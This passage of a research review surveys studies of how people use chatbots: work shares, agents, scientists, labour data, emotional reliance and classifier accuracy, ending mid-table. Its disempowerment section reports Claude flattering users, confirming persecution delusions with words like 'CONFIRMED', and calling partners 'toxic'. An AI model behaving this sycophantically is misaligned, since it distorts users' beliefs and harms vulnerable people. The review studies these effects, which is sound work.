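OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, covered many more people. More than 700 million people a week were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, and the share unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to over 70 per cent in a year. Most of that shift came from existing users changing their habits, and less from new users. About one message in ten involved tutoring. According to UNU's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 56 per cent of work messages asked ChatGPT to produce something.

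Version 3.0 of Signals, released in October 2026, extends the series to September 2026:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and questions about health, has been the largest topic since March 2025. ChatGPT's users have also changed, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). People with typically feminine first names sent 51.8 per cent of messages in September 2026, up from 42.2 per cent. The share sent by people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3 to 30.6 per cent.

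The non-work share of ChatGPT messages has grown within OpenAI's new series, and was 67.8 per cent in September 2026. OpenAI's earlier publication put it at over 70 per cent in June 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable and don't show that people had started to bring more work to ChatGPT. As Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, OpenAI had raised its monthly sample from 300,000 to a million messages and recalculated the earlier months.

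People almost certainly sent ChatGPT more work messages in 2026 than in 2024, even though work's share of messages fell. That holds if total messages grew more than 1.6-fold between the two dates, and they have almost certainly grown by more than that. The steep fall in programming's share is an even less reliable sign of falling use, because Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers who moved from the chat window to Codex would drop out of the figures even if they were using AI more than before. Computing tasks also fell on Claude.ai, from 40 per cent of conversations in March 2025 to 34 per cent that November, probably in part because users moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

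### Google, Microsoft and the reasons for disagreement

In July 2026, Google published *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April. It found some AI use in occupations that make up 88 per cent of US employment, but in the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21 per cent of the tasks. Only 14 per cent of use was for work.

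Outside work, questions about government services were almost twenty times as common as would be expected from the time people spend on such matters, and nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government questions came outside office hours. Google says that if AI saved each household user 30 minutes a week, the time would be worth about $100 billion a year in the US. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and ATLAS does not measure time saved.

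Microsoft's researchers separated the user's task in a conversation from the chatbot's, which the other companies mostly do not do. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the chatbot did. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is operating office equipment and the chatbot is training a person to use it. In 40 per cent of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. People mostly wanted information or help with writing, while Copilot mostly acted as a teacher or adviser. A later Microsoft study, *It's About Time* (December 2025), covered 37.5 million Copilot conversations. Health was the most common subject on phones at every hour, but on desktop computers work came first during office hours.

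So the companies disagree on a question as basic as how much of AI use is work:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | Message | Interaction |
| Products | Chat, Cowork and API | ChatGPT on individual plans | Gemini app, AI Mode in search, unpaid API |
| Outside work | 35% personal on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends; coursework separate | 67.8% | 86% |
| Automation | 45% of Claude.ai conversations (November 2025) | No equivalent | Under 10% of complex, non-routine office work |

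Differences between customers explain much of this. Claude attracts programmers, while many people use Google's AI Mode only to look something up. The share of use that counts as work also depends on whether a study counts conversations or messages. Suppose nine people each ask a chatbot a single personal question, and a tenth sends 30 messages about a spreadsheet in one conversation. Work makes up a tenth of the conversations but 30 of the 39 messages, or 77 per cent.

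Google and Anthropic also define automation differently. Google counts only attempts to have AI do a task from start to finish, and puts "partial drafting" in a separate category. Anthropic would count a one-line request to translate a document as automation. Google's 10 per cent and Anthropic's 45 per cent therefore can't show whether Gemini users delegate less than Claude users.

Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's findings by applying its general approach to the public WildChat conversations, which come from people who weren't using Claude. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) did this with about 789,000 conversations. The arts ranked first, whereas computing did in Anthropic's data, and only 0.4 per cent of occupations had AI use in three quarters of their tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's figure. WildChat is also unusual in some ways, such as its many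 image prompts, but the result makes it hard to treat any one company's users as representative of the economy.

### When the user writes one prompt

These categories were all designed for conversation, but work with AI agents often involves fewer exchanges. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions also scored 0.37 points higher on average on a five-point scale of autonomy. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and some gap remained when both products ran on the same model. The choice of product alone can therefore make a user look more inclined to automate.

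People can delegate more to an AI agent without watching it less. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about a fifth of sessions, while experienced users did so in over two fifths. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had stopped approving every action and instead stepped in when something looked wrong.

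Anthropic also studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, to see how people and Claude divide the decisions in a coding project and whether people without formal programming training can direct one. Anthropic describes the evidence as early signals. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out the growing amount of work in which programs start the agent.

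Outside programming, people use agents largely for paperwork. According to The Decoder, about half of 1.2 million Cowork sessions in May 2026 were for business operations or writing, including reports, checklists and presentations. Only a small share were for software, presumably because developers were using Claude Code.

### Scientists at work

The most detailed study of a single profession is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published in November. It covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, on individual plans. O*NET is too coarse for science, so the researchers used SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 scientific tasks that also estimates how long researchers spend on each. They could then compare what scientists bring to Claude with how they spend their time:

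| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

In a separate survey, 528 scientists put ideas first and data gathering second in importance to results. Claude was underused for both. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists Anthropic's explanations: gathering data often means physical work, some scientists prefer to have their own ideas, and an idea may come up during a session that the classifier labels as something else. The last explanation could matter a good deal, since the classifier can assign only one task to each session and often assigns the wrong one.

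Anthropic also modelled how much AI could speed up research. In statistics and computer science, output would roughly double with AI's current abilities and rise as much as 15 or 16 times if AI took over every non-physical step. The researchers present these as scenarios, not forecasts, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

A few days later, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that more than two thirds of them had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This finding is compatible with Anthropic's result on ideas, because OpenAI's figure counts people and Anthropic's counts sessions. A scientist who asks for an idea once in a hundred messages is counted in the two thirds. Both companies found that people often used their models for writing. In OpenAI's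 data, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages.

Scientists report large gains from AI. In Google's survey of more than 600 scientists, respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, also found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so the time saved may be shifting the delay from desk work to laboratory testing. OpenAI found similar gains, but Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted them because people judge their own productivity badly, and AI enthusiasts judge it worse, as 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. The evaluator METR has found that experienced programmers felt faster with AI while working more slowly. The scientists in OpenAI's study had signed up for a free research plan, so they were already interested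 in AI, and about 45 per cent of those surveyed said that having to check or correct the answers limited their value.

### What usage data can't show about jobs and wages

To know how exposed a job is, an economist needs to know how often people doing a certain task use AI for it. The logs contain the reverse, how often people using AI are doing that task. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(AI | task) = P(task | AI) × P(AI) / P(task)

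Estimating how much of a task involves AI from its share of conversations requires two figures that are not in the logs: the share of all work that involves AI and the share of all work that the task takes up. Correcting software errors, for example, made up 6 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. Suppose AI is involved in 5 per cent of all work. If correcting software errors takes up 0.5 per cent of all work, then AI is involved in 0.06 × 0.05 / 0.005, or 60 per cent, of that task. If it takes up 1 per cent, the answer is 30 per cent. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to turn conversation data into a risk for each occupation.

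Even a perfect measure of exposure would not show how employers respond to it. A firm whose accountants finish sooner may cut staff, take on more clients or let everyone go home earlier, and the chats would look the same in all three cases. Wages depend on those decisions too. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* compares unemployment risk and finds that conditions began to worsen before the chatbot's release, so a poor job market in a heavily exposed occupation is not enough evidence to blame AI. Google says that ATLAS can reveal little about whether AI is holding back entry-level hiring.

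To measure effects on employment, researchers need payrolls and hiring records, and AI developers have their own. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Output per person rose, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. The study follows the same employees over time, which is better evidence than a comparison of AI enthusiasts with everyone else. But Anthropic is growing fast and builds the agents itself, and it may have had other reasons to hire senior people. A bank or hospital that adopted the same agents could hire quite differently.

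## What have the studies of emotional reliance found?

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may harm a person's wellbeing or relationships. Loneliness doesn't show up in company records, so researchers who want to know how chatbots affect people's feelings have to ask them, run experiments, or look for clues in what they type. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies of emotional reliance that used all three methods.

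### Pet names and power users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, wrote 25 automated classifiers and used them to analyse more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations that no human read. Five classifiers cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other twenty detect specific signs, such as the user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user "honey". Because most conversations contain nothing emotional, they ran a specific classifier only if a related broad one had come back positive.

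The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. Each day they added that day's 1,000 heaviest users of the feature to a group of "power users". They followed these users over three months and compared them with randomly chosen voice users.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, some more than twice as often. But power users also varied widely. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 who mostly spoke English to ChatGPT. For most classifiers, most of these users triggered them in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this small group almost completely.

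Emotional signs held steady or became rarer over time for most power users, but became more common for a small number. It was impossible to tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives, such as a bereavement, had caused the increase.

The survey received 4,076 replies. Only a minority of either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. People who called it a friend also set off the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. However, the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

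### A month of daily chats

The second study was an experiment, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers gave people a special ChatGPT account and paid them $100 to use it for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. One version used text only, one had a neutral, professional voice, and one had an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. People in the open-ended groups talked about whatever they liked. Those in the personal groups received a daily prompt, such as to reflect on what they were grateful for, and those in the non-personal groups discussed subjects such as how historical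 events shaped modern technology.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use (1 to 5). The participants were not especially troubled, with an average dependence score of 1.45 after the first week, close to the bottom of the scale.

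The main results are regression coefficients. A coefficient estimates how much someone's final score differs with each condition, holding constant their starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot:

| Comparison | Who decided it | Loneliness | Contact with people | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | Chance | −0.04 | None reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
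| Engaging voice against text | Chance | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal against open-ended talk | Chance | +0.03 | None reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | The participant | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The last row describes a slope, so its numbers can't be compared in size with those in the other rows. All the differences between versions of ChatGPT are small.

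The data don't establish that heavy use of ChatGPT makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to chat. Their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Controlling for loneliness at the start helps only partly. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer, and the data would look the same as if the talking had caused the loneliness. An experiment could settle this by assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

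Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across all participants over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

The random assignment most clearly affected how much time people spent with the chatbot. People given the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text, or about 50 extra minutes over the month. That is a problem for the table's favourable results for voice, because they compare people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but keener than most text users. If keen users tend to become lonelier for other reasons, voice would look better in this comparison even if it had no effect. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since more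 than three in five recruits didn't finish and some versions may have lost more of their lonely users than others.

Comparing the two studies shows why random assignment matters. In an early sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, voice conversations set off most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. In the randomized trial, text conversations were more emotional. A likely explanation is that people who already want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, and the voice itself adds little. Fang and colleagues also suggest that people find it easier to type something private than to say it aloud where others can hear.

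The researchers wonder whether a chatbot should become more distant as someone uses it more, but their results give some reason for caution. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, those with the neutral voice, its most distant version, had less contact with others and more problematic use than text users. The neutral voice also failed more often than the engaging voice to offer support.

### Support, advice and companionship

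Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) followed in June. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April and used an automated analysis tool to find the "affective" ones, in which people talk to Claude out of emotional or psychological need. They first removed requests to produce content, such as stories and business documents, and ended up with 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9 per cent of the total.

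Most of these were about relationships with other people or personal growth. Companionship and roleplay together were less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1 per cent. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such roleplay, so the low figure depends on the product as well as on what people want. An app built for companionship would have very different figures.

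These percentages also depend on which conversations the researchers chose to count. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), the categories covered 86 per cent of the conversations that Claude had separately judged emotionally significant. The rest often involved medical information, dreams or poems, which the researchers deliberately excluded as requests for information. The 2.9 per cent would probably not include, for example, a frightened person asking what a scan result means.

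In fewer than 10 per cent of the supportive conversations, Claude refused a request or challenged something the user said. It did so mostly for safety, for example when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic sees a benefit in so little resistance, because people can discuss painful subjects without fear of judgement, and a risk, because they may get used to a degree of unconditional support that friends rarely give. The figure can't show which of these is happening, because the researchers didn't measure how often a good friend would have objected.

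The researchers also measured mood in conversations with at least six messages from the user. Claude rated the first three and the last three of these messages on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The ratings rose slightly on average, but they didn't change in the largest group of conversations, and large swings either way were uncommon. The researchers found this reassuring because it suggested that Claude was not generally drawing people into a downward spiral.

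That is weak evidence about how people felt. Suppose Marta Oduya, the invented baker, writes to Claude in a panic on the night of the flood, and an hour later they are working on the wording of an insurance claim. Claude might rate her first messages −0.5 and her last ones 0, an improvement of half a point, even though her cellar is still flooded. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that people may describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language.

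The study has a larger gap on reliance because it looked at conversations one at a time and did not follow users. The researchers said they had not yet studied emotional dependency, but they noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, which suggests how a habit might begin.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The June study also left out delusions and conspiracy theories. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined these and other ways in which Claude might weaken people's control over their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic and the others at ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

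In their terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could lead this person to believe that the forest is worthless scrubland. It could press them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really believe that, without misleading them about the facts. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think, and they might send it because they are short of time.

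This definition deliberately does not count influence or lost skill alone as disempowerment. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use satellite navigation is not disempowered, and neither is someone who simply takes advice. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, often with good reason.

A chat transcript rarely reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For beliefs, a mild case might be a failure to correct a mistaken statistic, and a moderate one might be agreement with a questionable belief. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written:

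| What may be distorted | What counts as severe | Severe cases, share of conversations | Signs that it happened, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

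The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones. Its figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking Claude's advice have little reason to return to tell it, and people who hold a false belief don't usually know that they do. The summary line of Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) describes the study as measuring how often AI undermines users' judgement. That is a stronger claim than the researchers made, because most of their figures concern risk.

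Claude rarely invented information, even in the moderate and severe belief cases. Most often it showed sycophancy, agreeing with what the user already thought at the expense of honest judgement. In one group of conversations, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude responded with words like "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for the agreement and then built on it, and their claims grew as the conversation went on.

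In the cases involving values, users asked who was right in a quarrel, and Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. In the cases involving actions, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Some users later wrote that the messages had not sounded like them.

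If a chatbot had a billion weekly users who each started five conversations a week, and severe belief cases occurred at the same rate as with Claude (0.076 per cent, or about one in 1,300 conversations), there would be 3.8 million severe cases every week. These would involve between 760,000 people, if the same people had all five of their conversations in this state, and 3.8 million, if each person had only one such conversation. OpenAI avoided this uncertainty in its October 2025 estimates by counting users instead of conversations.

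The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for roughly 40 per cent of conversations, the figure was under 1 per cent. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use Claude.

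Severe signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. The researchers treated vulnerability as one of four "amplifying factors", along with attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. As each factor became more severe, conversations tended to show more potential for disempowerment and more signs that it had happened, though none of the factors is disempowerment in itself.

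### Rising rates and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

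Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were released shortly before it, because the rates rose over several months and a change caused by a release alone should have come at once. Personal subjects became more common among the rated conversations, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of topics doesn't fully explain the increase.

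A change in who rates conversations might explain more. For example, 100 rated conversations might include 40 complaints about Claude's mistakes and 5 disempowering conversations. If a better model cuts the complaints to 10, only 70 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 5 to about 7 per cent with no additional cases. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but the data can't show whether Claude became more harmful.

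For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it than to conversations in general. They approved more often than average even when they had clearly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when there were signs of distorted values or actions, probably because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret. People seem able to judge advice after it has gone wrong, but they have no similar warning when a chatbot has persuaded them of a delusion.

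This matters because developers use human approval in training. They often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, and use its scores to reward the chatbot. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as Claude's ordinary ones, so the preference model didn't make the problem worse, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have, but didn't correct it either.

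### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the companies, had the comparison group that the 2025 trial lacked. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a control, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

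Over the two weeks, loneliness fell about a tenth of a standard deviation more among those who had stopped for the full period, a small change that would move a person of average loneliness to roughly the 46th percentile. They also met more people in person and felt more supported. They did not spend significantly less time working, and their general mood and wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the control group.

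More than 84 per cent of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges that people don't think of as social, like asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. About 8 per cent of those who gave up AI for two weeks volunteered that they had turned to other people for help they would normally have got from AI. The classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use would miss this kind of effect, because a conversation about a recipe contains nothing emotional.

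The experiment has weaknesses. Only 74 per cent of the control group finished, against 86 per cent of those who gave up AI for two weeks and earned a much larger bonus for it. About a fifth of the people who finished the two weeks without AI had broken the rules. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found was a third of that size, so the estimate could easily change in a repeat. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who rely on it most, the group most relevant to a study of reliance.

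### How much, or how?

*Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, reports that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage. Anthropic asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and how capable people felt. Faisal reports that just under 70 per cent said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. People who used AI deliberately tended to do better. Young adults reported the steepest fall in how capable they felt.

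Nobody assigned these users to be deliberate, so cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who is sleeping well and enjoys their job may find it easier to use any tool with a purpose. A company that earns money from use also has an interest in finding that the amount of use hardly matters.

But the university experiment had a similar result on that question. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of minutes people had spent on AI each day made no difference to how much they benefited from stopping, while those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. Accounts of the 2025 trial, by contrast, emphasise heavy daily use. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the strongest link in that trial was between time spent and emotional dependence on the chatbot, and measured dependence on a product naturally tends to rise with use. The links with loneliness and social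 contact were weaker.

The two groups of researchers still draw different conclusions. Anthropic's results suggest that people can avoid trouble by using AI thoughtfully, but the Stanford-led experiment suggests that even with sensible, practical use, people may lose some contact with others without noticing.

### Companions, grief and the word "addiction"

Some apps, unlike ChatGPT and Claude, exist to provide an artificial friend or partner, and independent researchers have studied them more closely than the developers have. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review for a wellness app, Moen (2026) reports that people in brief experiments felt less lonely after a session with a companion chatbot, and that talking to another person helped about as much. But when researchers followed over 2,000 adults for a year, greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and loneliness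 predicted greater use. If both are true, each could reinforce the other, which would make the link between heavy use and loneliness in OpenAI's data even harder to interpret.

*Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and that reduced contact with other people accounted for the link. This fits the result of the deactivation experiment, but the two studies are not fully independent because several researchers worked on both.

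*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. OpenAI saw the same reaction when it replaced GPT-4o, the model used in its trial with MIT.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that people form bonds that matter to them, but think the evidence falls short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement instead. A trial cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also suggests caution about the word "addiction". Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended,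 the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

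## How accurate are the figures?

For nearly every percentage in these studies, a language model labelled transcripts and a program counted the labels. The labels covered things like whether a chat was about rent, whether the user was lonely or whether the task had succeeded. Models are much more accurate at some of these judgements than at others.

### Sorting by topic

Anthropic Insights is most accurate when it sorts conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues tested its sorting on chats written by Claude, so that they knew the topics in advance. They chose 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning, and Claude divided these into narrower ones and wrote 19,476 chats about them in 15 languages. Anthropic Insights summarised and clustered the chats without access to the list of subjects. Claude then used the list to match each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94 per cent of the chats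 under the right subject, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92 per cent in every language.

On a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Some of these subjects overlapped, so a chat about a miracle cure might count as a fringe conspiracy theory or as pseudoscientific health advice. The researchers also suspect that Claude was too evasive to write good examples.

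The list of subjects made the test easier. When the tool had to generate its own broad categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". That label isn't exactly wrong, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how often people discuss geopolitics.

Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of the tool's summaries accurate. Most errors came from long chats on several topics, where Claude sometimes left out a request but usually kept the most harmful one. They also reviewed 5,904 conversations that the tool had assigned to clusters. In an average cluster, about 3 per cent didn't clearly belong. Many of these were close to the cluster's topic, such as a stock analysis request placed in a cluster about business case studies.

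These results apply only to topics. In August 2026 Anthropic warned that the 2024 paper had not validated clusters in which Claude judges its own behaviour or the user's feelings, and asked researchers not to cite the accuracy figures for such clusters. The 94 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that Claude can recognise flattery or distress.

### Anthropic's advice on reading clusters

The warning was part of a guide for the three outside research groups in Anthropic's pilot. The guide covers several ways clusters can mislead.

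Claude will answer any question about a conversation, even if the conversation contains no answer. Anthropic's example is a question about each user's attitude to running. If a user wants book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something, however small, and the clusters will suggest that things go wrong all the time. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to pick out the relevant conversations with a separate classifier first.

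Claude also tends to make clusters sound worse than they are. Its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because the tool was partly meant to find misuse, but Claude has this tendency regardless. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The label may then describe the most worrying chats in the cluster better than the typical ones.

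The size of a cluster is also unreliable. Clustering the same data twice produces different boundaries, and small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to see what each category contains.

Finally, each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If Marta Oduya, the invented baker, finishes her letter to the landlord and then asks how to dry out a wet oven, the count will include only one of the two requests.

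These faults were hard to catch in the pilot. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. It removed all the results of one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording was at fault.

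### Looking for something rare

Counting errors matter most when the behaviour is rare, as the most worrying behaviours usually are. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains some harmful behaviour, and a classifier checks a million conversations for it. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning it catches 90 per cent of the real cases, and a specificity of 95 per cent, meaning it correctly passes over 95 per cent of the conversations without the behaviour.

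| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |

The measured rate is 5.1 per cent, about 50 times the true rate, and fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged conversations are real cases. Ordinary conversations are so common that mistakes on a small share of them far outnumber the real cases, even though the classifier isn't especially bad.

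Tamkin and colleagues found errors of this sort in Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because the personal details made the requests look like attempts to track someone. They had also flagged Dungeons & Dragons players for listing the combat statistics of imaginary creatures.

A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards to the truth:

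true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.05085 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00085 / 0.85 = 0.001, the true rate of one in 1,000.

When a behaviour is rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the researcher believes the specificity is 95 per cent but it is 94.9, the formula gives 0.22 per cent, more than double the true rate. If it is 95.1, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. A researcher would have to label nearly 50,000 ordinary conversations by hand to measure the specificity to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

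A better solution is to reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a second classifier, with the same error rates, rechecks the 50,850 flagged conversations. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will keep 810 real cases and about 2,500 false ones, so about a quarter of the remaining flagged conversations will be real. In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent, because both models read the same ambiguous text and may share biases.

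### Which studies report their errors?

The formula requires the sensitivity and specificity. A researcher can also use equivalent figures, such as precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (another name for sensitivity), if they know how the test sample differs from the real traffic. Few of the developers' studies publish these figures for their main categories. Some outside studies do, including *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, and *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users.

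| Study | What the model judged | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
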